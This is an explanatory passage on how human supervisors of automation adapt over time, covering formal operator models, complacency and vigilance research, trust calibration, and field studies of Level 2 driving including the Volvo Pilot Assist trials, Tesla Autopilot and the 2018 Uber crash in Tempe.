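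In 2012 they and their colleagues applied this to a radiation therapy machine based on the Therac-25, which had killed patients. The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times as strong and needs a device called a spreader in the beam's path. Without the spreader, the dose can be lethal. The search showed that the X-ray beam could fire without the spreader if the operator selected X-ray mode by accident, corrected the mistake and then started the treatment too quickly. Even a careful operator could make and correct this slip, and an experienced one would probably work quickly, so practice could make this sequence more likely.

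A second technique models lapses of attention, in which the operator overlooks a condition and so skips an activity, starts it when it isn't appropriate or repeats it needlessly. This seems the closest that task models come to representing an operator who has stopped checking. In the redesigned car, a single lapse at the indicator light would presumably be enough for the car to run the red light again.

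A third technique generates misunderstandings between people. Bolton and Bass used it on a procedure in which an air traffic controller gives two pilots a new heading. One pilot enters it, and the other reads it back to the controller. They checked whether the aircraft ends up on the heading the controller intended.

| Miscommunications allowed | States visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
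| 0 | 6,498 | 3.6 s | property holds |
| 1 | 77,177 | 4.5 s | property holds |
| 2 | 415,537 | 4.6 s | counterexample |

In the counterexample, both pilots mishear the heading, and then the controller mishears the read-back as the correct one. The guarantee therefore covers at most one miscommunication, however likely a second one is. If each of these two exchanges fails independently with probability $q$, both fail with probability $q^2$, which is one in 10,000 when $q$ is 1%. If crews become careless with a familiar routine and $q$ rises to 3%, the double failure becomes nine times as likely, but the results in the table don't change.

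The order in which people do things matters too. A landing checklist includes arming the spoilers, plates on the wings that reduce lift. Pilots generally follow the listed order but don't have to. When Bolton and Bass let the modelled pilot complete the items in any order, the pilot could arm the spoilers before the landing gear doors had opened, which can make the spoilers deploy too early and cause a hard landing. A model that assumes the listed order no longer describes a crew that starts taking shortcuts with the checklist, and the any-order model applies instead.

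### When the operator is wrong about the machine

The driver in the cruise-control example acts as if the system were off when it is on. This mismatch between what an operator believes about the machine's state and its actual state is called mode confusion. Researchers can look for some of its causes without modelling a person. Bolton and colleagues describe a check of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein. José Campos and Michael Harrison found that pressing a certain key replaced the message that medicine was flowing, even though the medicine was still flowing. That is a flaw in the display, but whether it would confuse a nurse depends on what the nurse already believes.

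Other researchers therefore model the belief as a second, simpler machine that runs alongside the real one. Each button press and each change on the display updates both. If $s$ is the machine's actual state, $b$ is what the operator believes, and $\alpha$ translates the machine's detailed state into the operator's coarser terms, the property to check is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(b = \alpha(s)).$$

A counterexample is a sequence of ordinary events after which the two disagree.

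The computer scientist John Rushby and his colleagues used a model checker in this way on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. An autopilot can climb at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. In both cases it should level off at the altitude the pilot has selected, provided that another mode, altitude capture, is armed. If the pilot wrongly thinks altitude capture is armed, the aircraft may climb through its assigned altitude into airspace where another aircraft is flying. Models of pilots' beliefs about these modes reproduced conditions that can lead to such altitude violations.

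Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann compared diagrams of the machine with diagrams of the operator's beliefs for systems including an autopilot. They later reversed the procedure. The analyst first specifies which machine states the operator must be able to tell apart, and an algorithm then merges the other states as far as it can without creating a mismatch. The result determines what the display has to show.

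All of this depends on modelling the operator's beliefs correctly. Bolton and colleagues report that a person's mental model is difficult to extract, and they cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people's actual mental models are incomplete and unstable. Denis Javaux instead started with everything an operator needs to know about an autopilot, then let the knowledge degrade where it is rarely used. The remaining knowledge led to mode confusion in rare conditions. This fits Bainbridge's point about rarely used knowledge and shows that a formal analysis can include forgetting, at least as a snapshot of what an operator still knows after a long uneventful period.

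### The same operator on every run

Size is the most familiar limit of model checking. In the 2011 benchmarks, some very simple tasks with overlapping actions produced more than half a trillion states, which the program could still handle. Run times for state spaces of about the same size differed by a factor of seven. A realistic device would add far more variables. But this limit is easing. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses*, call their earlier translation "extremely statespace inefficient". According to Bolton and Bass, an improved one reduced a model of a pain-relief pump from 4,072,083 states to 15,388, and the time for one check from 90 seconds to under six. Including the operator can even make a model smaller, because the search can ignore whatever the modelled person would never do, but this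 saving depends on trusting the operator model.

Time is harder to deal with. The modelled driver acts once per position, so the driver can't notice between two positions that the car isn't slowing and then brake. The counterexample therefore doesn't prove that a real driver would run the light, but it is a good reason to test the design on people, which is how Bolton and colleagues suggest using such results. The same coarseness can also hide dangers. The lorry example depended on whether the driver brakes within 5.4 seconds, and a model that contains only the order of events can't express this. Wang and Pinto's survey lists twelve formal models or groups of models. By their count, five can handle properties that involve time, and only one can handle probabilities.

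The most important limit here is that the driver's rules are fixed, and unlimited computing power would not change that. Variables can record what the driver has done or noticed during a run, but the conditions for checking an indicator or pressing a brake stay the same throughout. The cruise-control run also ends at the intersection, and the next search begins with the same driver, so the driver never learns from a year of uneventful drives.

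Wang and Pinto call trust, boredom and similar hard-to-measure factors "hidden states". One account they survey treats complacency as a quantity that changes as the operator interacts with the automation and that affects where the operator looks. In another, trust influences how much people rely on a system, and their experience of relying on it then changes their trust. Mechanisms like these suit a model of an operator who adapts, but none of the twelve formal entries focuses on trust, boredom, complacency or vigilance. Wang and Pinto found computational models of trust among the simulations instead, which generally support time and chance well. A simulation tries only some of the possible runs, so it can miss a dangerous one. Engineers who want a more lifelike operator therefore have to give up the exhaustive search that is possible with a simple one.

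There are partial exceptions. Bolton and colleagues mention a cognitive model of a vending-machine customer with simple rules for habituation, impatience and carefulness. A modeller can also include an unresponsive operator from the start. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) does this for a pilot whose automation asks for agreement when it judges a sensor unreliable. The search found a two-step counterexample in which the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees and the unreliable sensor stays in use. So a proof can take account of an operator who does nothing, but only if the model includes that possibility. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, doubts that a completely realistic formal model of a person is a reasonable goal, since nobody can foresee everything a person might do.

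Recent work relies less on rules written by hand. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people dress, describes related projects that represent the person with both continuous and discrete variables and use statistical model checking. This method estimates the probability of success from many sampled runs instead of an exhaustive search. Other researchers monitor the robot and adjust its behaviour during the task.

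*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) observes that formal work on people and automation still relies mostly on "static or normative human models". It instead starts with ACT-R, a computer simulation of human cognition, and uses a learning algorithm to build a finite-state model from the simulated person's behaviour. The software then searches for a strategy that keeps the automation safe with that person. If there is none, the engineers refine the human model or change what the automation can do. This makes it easier to replace an operator model that no longer fits, but someone still has to notice the mismatch. The learned model also inherits the simulation's errors. For example, if the simulated person never gets bored with a reliable machine, the proof will not account for boredom.

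## Why do people behave differently once they trust automation?

A simulated operator who never gets bored is a poor substitute for a real one, and boredom is only part of what the simulation leaves out. Researchers and journalists often use "over-trust" to describe three quite different kinds of behavioural adaptation, meaning the unintended changes in behaviour that follow the introduction of a new system.

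Risk compensation is taking more risks when one feels protected. A driver with better brakes may go faster in the rain while still paying full attention. Complacency is checking a machine less than its failures warrant and attending to something else instead. The vigilance decrement, which Bainbridge described, is the decline in attention over a single watch, and it affects even people who distrust the machine. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, based on interviews with sixty Australian drivers, lists altered risk tolerance, reduced engagement and loss of skill as separate themes.

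A safety argument needs to distinguish deliberate changes in behaviour from lapses in attention because they need different remedies. A rest break does nothing to change the mind of a driver who has decided that it is safe to follow more closely. A leaflet about the system's limits does little to keep a driver alert after forty minutes on an empty motorway.

### Risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, developed the boldest theory of risk compensation from the early 1980s and set it out in the book *Target Risk* (1994). Wilde proposed that everyone has a target level of risk, which depends on the gains and losses they expect from risky and from careful behaviour. People compare the risk they perceive with this target and adjust their behaviour until the two match, much as a thermostat does with temperature. A safety device lowers the perceived risk but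 doesn't change the target, so drivers speed up, brake later or drive more until the perceived risk returns to the target. Wilde argued that accident losses per head return to their old level in the long run, and that only measures that change the target, such as rewards for accident-free driving, reduce them permanently.

Suppose a device would cut risk by a fraction $b$ if nobody changed their behaviour, and the change in behaviour multiplies risk by $1 + c$. The new risk is

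$$R' = R\,(1-b)(1+c).$$

If a device cuts risk by a fraction $b$ and drivers respond by behaving more dangerously by a fraction $c$, they cancel the benefit completely when $c = b/(1-b)$. If the device halves the risk, drivers have to behave twice as dangerously to cancel the benefit. If they become only 20% more dangerous, risk still falls by 40%. Risk homeostasis is the claim that $c$ settles at exactly the cancelling value across a whole population. The claim that $c$ is sometimes greater than zero is much less controversial.

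Wilde's strongest evidence came from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis that had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer during hard braking, with otherwise identical taxis that lacked them. The taxis had 747 accidents over three years, and those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hidden sensors in ten cars of each kind recorded more extreme braking in the cars with anti-lock brakes. Observers posing as ordinary passengers on 113 rides found that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. In the fourth year, the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records, and accidents fell considerably. Wilde took this as a change in target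 risk, although ordinary incentives could also explain it.

The study is unusual in having both accident records and direct observation of behaviour, and the two are consistent. But it doesn't establish that drivers fully offset the benefit of better brakes. If the two groups had been the same size, chance alone could have moved the ratio of their accident rates by about 15% in either direction, enough to hide a small benefit. Taxi drivers also have more reason than most people to use better brakes to make quicker trips.

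The main objection to Wilde is that compensation is usually partial. In a long-term analysis for the US road safety regulator, Kahane and Dang (2009) found that anti-lock brakes reduced cars' involvement in crashes by about 6%, a disappointing but real benefit, with a net effect on fatal crashes close to zero. Compensation also varies with what drivers can feel. Sagberg and colleagues (1997) observed taxis in Oslo and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely, while airbags made no detectable difference. Drivers feel the brakes every day but may never experience an airbag deploying. Driving automation is more like the brakes, since its owner feels it working all the time.

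Another problem with the theory is that nobody can measure target risk independently. If accidents fall after a safety measure, a defender can always reply that target risk must have fallen too.

Evidence about automation is more mixed. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle in front. Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) had 18 drivers follow another car round a test track while doing a second task, both with and without the system. With it on, the drivers did better at the second task but took longer to react to the brake lights ahead. Drivers who scored high on sensation seeking reacted later and stayed in their lane less well than low scorers. Trust in the system rose with use, and a simulated failure did not lower it.

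These drivers could hardly respond to the added safety by speeding up, because the system controlled their speed, so they gave more attention to the other task. This counts as risk compensation, since someone who feels safe enough to look away is accepting more risk, but the change is in their attention and looks the same as complacency. Where drivers choose their own speed and gap, the findings conflict. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found that drivers using adaptive cruise control went faster and followed more closely, whereas other researchers have found no change, or longer gaps and lower speeds among experienced users. An engineer can't add a standard allowance for risk compensation to a safety argument, because even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

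### The complacency experiments

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) demonstrated complacency in a classic laboratory experiment, reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. In a simple computer flight simulation, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments, each making a gauge's pointer drift off centre. The computer detected most of them and corrected those within four seconds. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters had warned all the participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

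Some participants had automation with constant reliability, which caught 14 of 16 malfunctions in every block for half of them and 9 of 16 for the other half. For the rest, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was about 72% in both the constant and variable conditions. In the first block, participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's misses they detected. In each of the eleven later blocks, those with variable automation detected more.

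*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants. Participants detected an average of roughly 82% of the malfunctions the computer missed when its reliability varied and 33% when its reliability was constant, although the computer was equally reliable on average in both conditions. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. About 5% of all malfunctions went uncorrected by either the computer or the participant under variable reliability, compared with about 19% under constant reliability.

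Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people who repeatedly see a device behave the same way form a view of it early on and stop revising it. A more surprising result was that, among people with constant automation, the level of reliability made no difference. Those whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block monitored it no better than those whose computer missed two. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, people used to constant reliability improved but still didn't catch up with the other participants.

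The second finding of the 1993 paper is probably more important for telling the mechanisms apart. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, people detected failures very efficiently under either kind of automation. So they could watch gauges well for half an hour, and did it poorly only when other tasks competed for their attention.

The experiment lasted only two hours, and its automation missed one fault in eight, which is too many for any car a manufacturer could sell. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used much more reliable automation and found that people monitored it less well as its reliability rose, which should worry car makers.

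### Is it a mistake to look less?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain this change in behaviour mainly in terms of attention. They report that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They link it to automation bias, in which people rely on a decision aid instead of checking for themselves. Someone with this bias may fail to act because the aid gave no alert, or may follow wrong advice, and neither training nor instructions prevent the bias.

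In their account, reliable automation and a heavy workload lead a person to shift attention away from the automated task, so the person knows less about what the machine is doing. Usually nothing bad follows because the machine is working, and this makes the person more willing to look away next time. Only a failure makes the person less willing, and failures are rare. The driver in the cruise-control proof has no such feedback loop because the driver's rules stay fixed.

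Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki object to the word "complacency". A person with several things to watch has to switch between them, and even someone who does this perfectly will miss some events that happen between looks. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that the operator was careless. To prove carelessness, a researcher would have to work out how often the operator should have looked, and then find that the operator looked less often than that.

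Suppose that failures arrive at rate $\lambda$, that each causes harm $K$ unless the operator notices it within $T$ seconds, and that each look costs $c$ in attention taken from other things. A look is useful if a failure began in the last $T$ seconds, which has a probability of about $\lambda T$. Looking is therefore worth the trouble as long as

$$\lambda\, T K > c.$$

If $T$ is five seconds and a driver considers a crash a million times as bad as the bother of one look, looking is worthwhile if failures come more often than once in five million seconds, or about 1,400 hours of driving. Once the machine is better than that, it is sensible, on these terms, to stop looking altogether. The miss probability then jumps from near zero to one, and the rate of harm from near zero to $\lambda$. A small improvement in the machine has made the combined system more dangerous without anyone making a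 mistake.

Real drivers don't know $\lambda$, and they cut back gradually instead of all at once. But the model shows why the safety argument still fails even if the operator's behaviour is defensible. The driver's $K$ probably leaves out much of the harm to other people, so a rate of looking that suits the driver can be too low for everyone else. Looking less often also raises the miss probability, whether or not the driver was wrong to look away.

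The right remedy depends on whether drivers who look away are mistaken or rational. If they wrongly believe that the system never fails, correcting the belief should help. If they are right about how rare failures are and find looking a nuisance, a reminder to pay attention doesn't change whether looking is worth the trouble, but an alarm that makes looking away more annoying than looking does. The constant-reliability participants whose computer missed seven of 16 faults seem to have made an error, since it is hard to think of a sensible reason not to monitor that computer. Moray could still answer that nobody had told them how serious a missed fault would be. Owners of a car that fails once in several years are more plausibly acting rationally.

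### More automation and worse failures

The same trade-off appears when researchers vary how much a machine does rather than how reliably it works. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is low if a machine only gathers information, higher if it interprets the information, and higher still if it selects an action or carries it out. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less to do, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The declines were largest once the machine went beyond interpreting information and began to select actions.

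A Level 2 car is well past that point, since it decides how to steer and does the steering itself. A system that only highlights a pedestrian on the windscreen leaves the driver to decide what to do, and this evidence suggests that its failures should be easier to handle.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the trade-off when they studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work done by professionals. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test because the degree of automation had shown no effect in it. It is therefore unclear how far the effect applies to trained crews with written procedures. There is less reason to think drivers are exempt, because they mostly work alone and learn the system by using it, which makes them more like the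 laboratory volunteers.

### When watching wears people out

People can lose vigilance even without a competing task. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within the first half hour they began to miss more of them, and this result is the source of the half-hour limit that Bainbridge quotes.

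When people spent 40 minutes in a simulated, partially automated car watching for hazards that could defeat the automation, they detected fewer as the drive went on. They did worse when the monitoring was more demanding, and they reported high workload and stress, which suggests that monitoring drains people instead of merely boring them. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed nearly the opposite, that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task and is then too small when demand suddenly rises. Both theories predict worse monitoring, but they have different implications for design, since drivers should monitor less if monitoring exhausts them but need more to do if idleness shrinks their attention.

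Drivers' thoughts also wander, and *Trust rises, attention falls* (2026) connects this with trust. In its experiment, 55 drivers with no hands-on experience of Level 2 automation supervised a simulated car on a Japanese expressway for 15 minutes. Beforehand, each heard a minimal briefing, one on how the system senses the road, or one on its limits. Their average trust, rated from 0 to 100, was 54 at the start, 58 after the briefing, 69 after a short practice drive and 68 at the end. Which briefing they heard made no significant difference to how their trust developed.

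Drivers whose trust had grown more also reported more mind-wandering. The correlation was 0.30, so the two shared about 9% of their variation, and it doesn't show which caused which. Most of the rise in trust had happened by the end of the practice drive, before the long stretch in which minds could wander, although the last trust rating came just after an emergency takeover, which may have lowered it. Drivers with more orderly glance patterns reported less mind-wandering but were no quicker to take over in that emergency. The experiment therefore provides more support for a link between trust and mind-wandering than for a link between either of them and slow reactions.

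The briefing on the system's limits did not keep drivers alert. Drivers who heard it reported the most mind-wandering, though that difference could be due to chance. They also took over more slowly than drivers who had learned how the system senses the road. One explanation in the paper is that they were waiting for the rain or fog they had heard about, and the weather stayed fine.

### What changes people's trust

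Lee and See (2004) gave the most widely used definition of trust in automation, as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This trust can be based on what the system does, how it works or what its designers intended it for. It is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A manual can explain how the system works and what it is for, but drivers see its performance for themselves, and that seems to influence their trust more.

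Operators keep calibrating their trust in automation as they use it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) modelled this process and tested the model in two simulator studies. Trust grew while the automation worked, fell after a takeover request or a malfunction, and recovered with further trouble-free driving. The recovery suggests that one fright may not keep a driver careful for good.

*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review for the British government, concludes that drivers are less attentive and responsive when their trust doesn't match the system's abilities. But trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire about it is a weak measure of how drivers actually monitor the system. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) found that drivers' self-reported trust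 diverged from objective measures of trust in a simulator. A manufacturer therefore can't show that its customers watch the road just by showing that they report sensible levels of trust.

*Long-term is no term* (Nkusi and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), reviews research on repeated use. TUM describes the paper as an examination of how researchers use and misuse the phrase "long-term". According to the university's summary in *Trust in automated driving systems*, trust depends on the sequence of experiences and their perceived quality, as well as their duration. On this view, two drivers with a hundred hours each can have very different levels of trust if only one of them has had to intervene to get the car out of trouble.

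The group's own simulator experiments gave similar results. Forty-five people supervised a partially automated car on an urban commute, in five drives over about two weeks. For 22 of them, the system handled everything until late in the last drive. For the other 23, the system reached its limits five times per drive and alerted them to take over with four seconds' notice. This second group trusted the system less and looked at the instrument display more. When the car failed without warning to react to a construction barrier, they also intervened sooner on average. Both groups spent about 20% of the time looking away from the road throughout, perhaps because a gaze monitor sounded an alarm whenever drivers looked away for too long. Longer single glances seemed to become more common, especially in the first group, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically.

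The comparison has a weakness because the two groups took part months apart and the drivers who encountered the automation's limits had also practised taking over more than twenty times. Their quicker reactions may be due as much to practice as to lower trust. Either way, hours of use alone describe a driver's experience poorly. A manufacturer that repeats its controllability test on people who have owned the car for a year would also need to know how often the automation had reached its limits while they were driving.

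## Do drivers change in the same way on real roads?

Most studies that put cameras in real cars find that drivers pay less attention to the road once they are used to partial automation. The size of this drop varies widely between groups of drivers, and some people also become more distracted when they steer the same car themselves.

### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 saloons to volunteers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system with which drivers are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the volunteers used the car as if it were their own while cameras recorded them.

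Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, reported on the first ten drivers. IIHS's original announcement, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), said that drivers used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the video, recoded all the Volvo footage and corrected the figure to 17 times, which it described as a comparison with the start of the study. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, give 17.4 as the comparison with manual driving in weeks 3 and 4, and 9.6 as the comparison with the drivers' own first two weeks on Pilot Assist.

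These ratios are based on very little driving. For weeks 3 and 4, the analysts had about one hour of usable motorway footage with Pilot Assist on, across all ten drivers. The drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes, compared with 0.6% of their manual driving. The ratio of 17.4 has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 88, so there is good evidence of an increase, but its size is uncertain.

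The 2024 paper adds 19 more drivers. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during routine servicing, without the researchers asking, so Reagan and colleagues grouped the drivers by software version. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which made the automatic steering drop out less often. Group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of motorway time that drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls.

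| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In their first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. In the next two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled and exceeded the level for manual driving, though for group A the rise in this combined measure falls just short of statistical significance. A manufacturer that tested these drivers only in the first two weeks might have concluded that the system makes drivers more careful. Some drivers tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it, so part of the rise may come from the change in who was using it.

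Group C was distracted for about a third of its time on Pilot Assist from the start. The researchers had recruited these drivers for their motorway mileage and emphasised the automation's benefits in their training, whereas the training for groups A and B emphasised its limits. Group C also had nine drivers and newer software, so nobody can say which difference mattered. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may bring the distraction on sooner.

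The hours of use fit that suggestion. In the first two weeks, the footage contains about ten minutes of Pilot Assist per driver in group A and two hours per driver in group C. If habits depend on hours of use, drivers in group C may have finished a careful phase in their first few days.

### Drivers also get used to the car

Groups A and C also became more distracted in manual driving, perhaps because they had got used to the car or stopped thinking about the cameras. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern over a longer period. Thirty people with no experience of automation drove a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks. They did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on. Without the manual comparison,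 researchers would have attributed the whole increase to the automation.

Strayer and colleagues also measured the drivers' mental workload before and after those weeks. At first, workload was higher with automation than without, which they interpret as drivers paying more attention to the road. By the end it had fallen, but only on the easier stretch of motorway. This is consistent with the cautious start of groups A and B, and suggests that drivers relax where they have found that little goes wrong.

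*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, the British government's review of 59 studies, finds that drivers are generally less attentive and less aware of their surroundings with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. The evidence on workload is mixed. In one of its surveys, only 9% of more than 700 people knew that Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Some respondents didn't own a Tesla, but the result makes it harder to believe that all drivers who look away have weighed the risk correctly.

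The rapid review included only five studies that followed drivers' everyday car use over a long period, and only one took place in the United Kingdom. The review also warns policymakers against relying too heavily on these results for newer systems that start manoeuvres on their own.

The interviews with 60 Australian drivers in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* also showed that people adapt to the warnings as well as to the driving. Tesla drivers in another month-long trial learned to nudge the wheel just in time to stop reminders from escalating, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Interviews can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure, but they can't establish how common or how dangerous a change is, partly because drivers can't report hazards they never saw.

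### Tesla drivers who responded in time

The best-known evidence that drivers stay vigilant also comes from MIT. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues put cameras in Tesla owners' cars. The owners drove 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance". According to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology forum Slashdot, drivers anticipated 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other", and the researchers found no slow or missed responses.

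The study found zero misses in 8,729 situations, but all of these were disengagements. If a driver is reading a message while Autopilot drifts towards a lorry and then corrects itself, the driver has missed a dangerous moment, but the event isn't in the sample because Autopilot stayed on. The sample therefore can't show that the miss probability is below about one in 2,900, which would be the 95% confidence bound if the situations were a random sample. The study is good evidence that drivers who took over usually did so in time, but much weaker evidence about how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

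The drivers also had good reason to watch the road. According to Rei, the cars covered 323,384 miles in total, which works out to roughly one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot. Rei says Fridman and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that drivers learned the system's limits through use and frequent problems kept them from trusting it too much. If so, drivers might supervise a better system less well. Most of the miles were on software that was already old in 2019, so the reassuring result may not apply to a system that goes thousands of miles between problems.

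The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* criticised the MIT study for relying too much on machine learning and avoiding the hard questions about human behaviour, but acknowledged that the researchers had disclosed some of its limitations. InsideEVs' *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study* reported on a later study with MIT data, which found that drivers looked away from the road or did other things more often when using systems like Autopilot than when driving without them.

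Both findings can be true. One participant in Fridman's study described on Slashdot how they had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests poorly. A driver who knows this can look away on a quiet stretch and still be ready at the next crest. But this kind of vigilance offers little protection against a failure the driver hasn't seen before.

### What company reports leave out

Companies that test automated cars pay people to watch the road, so these drivers might adapt less. California requires the companies to report their disengagements every year, which occur when the automation hands over control or the test driver takes it. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015, which cover 460,097 miles, 92% of them driven by Google's cars. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise reaction times. After 652 system failures,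 their drivers took control in about 0.83 seconds on average, similar to the braking reaction times other researchers had measured in ordinary test cars.

Reaction times rose slightly as each company accumulated miles. The correlation was 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. This is plausible, but the miles are the company's total, so a newly hired driver counts as having the same experience as one who has been there from the start. The kinds of failure may also have changed as the software improved. And timing starts when the car alerts the driver, so it leaves out noticing a failure without an alert, which is probably the hardest part of supervising.

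Companies can't easily be compared either. Google reported about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980, but Google counted a driver's decision to take over only when safety required it. The reports are better evidence that drivers prevent crashes. Google simulated the 69 reported cases in which its drivers intervened, and found that 13 would have ended in a collision without them.

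Nobody can calculate a miss probability from these reports, because no disengagement occurs when a supervisor overlooks a failure. Later reports are even less informative about adaptation. California required companies to state drivers' reaction times only in early versions, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

### The supervisor in Tempe

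On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over when necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how much depended on that operator.

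The car was travelling at about 45 mph. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking hard, to allow for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the crash had become unavoidable by then, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

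The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

This operator had completed a three-week course and driven the 11-mile test route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, at one point for 26.5 seconds straight. Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone at the wheel, and a camera in the car was filming her. But supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos, and Uber could not document how often it had made spot checks. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators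 in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), while its competitor Cruise used two.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That may be right, although streaming a television show is a more deliberate choice than gradually checking less. A single crash also can't show how the other operators behaved. Uber relied on the attention of its 254 operators in Tempe as a safety measure but didn't measure it, even though it had cameras that could have shown how often they looked away. Measuring that would have been a first step towards estimating the miss probability. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began to monitor attentiveness in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched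 on.

### Does the change cancel the safety gain?

More distraction doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, because the automation is also steering and braking. Suppose, for illustration, that a distracted driver is three times as likely to crash as an attentive one, with or without automation. In weeks 3 and 4, group C in the Volvo study was distracted for 33.7% of the time with Pilot Assist and 18.7% without it. The extra distraction multiplies the risk by

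$$\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.337}{1 + 2 \times 0.187} \approx 1.22.$$

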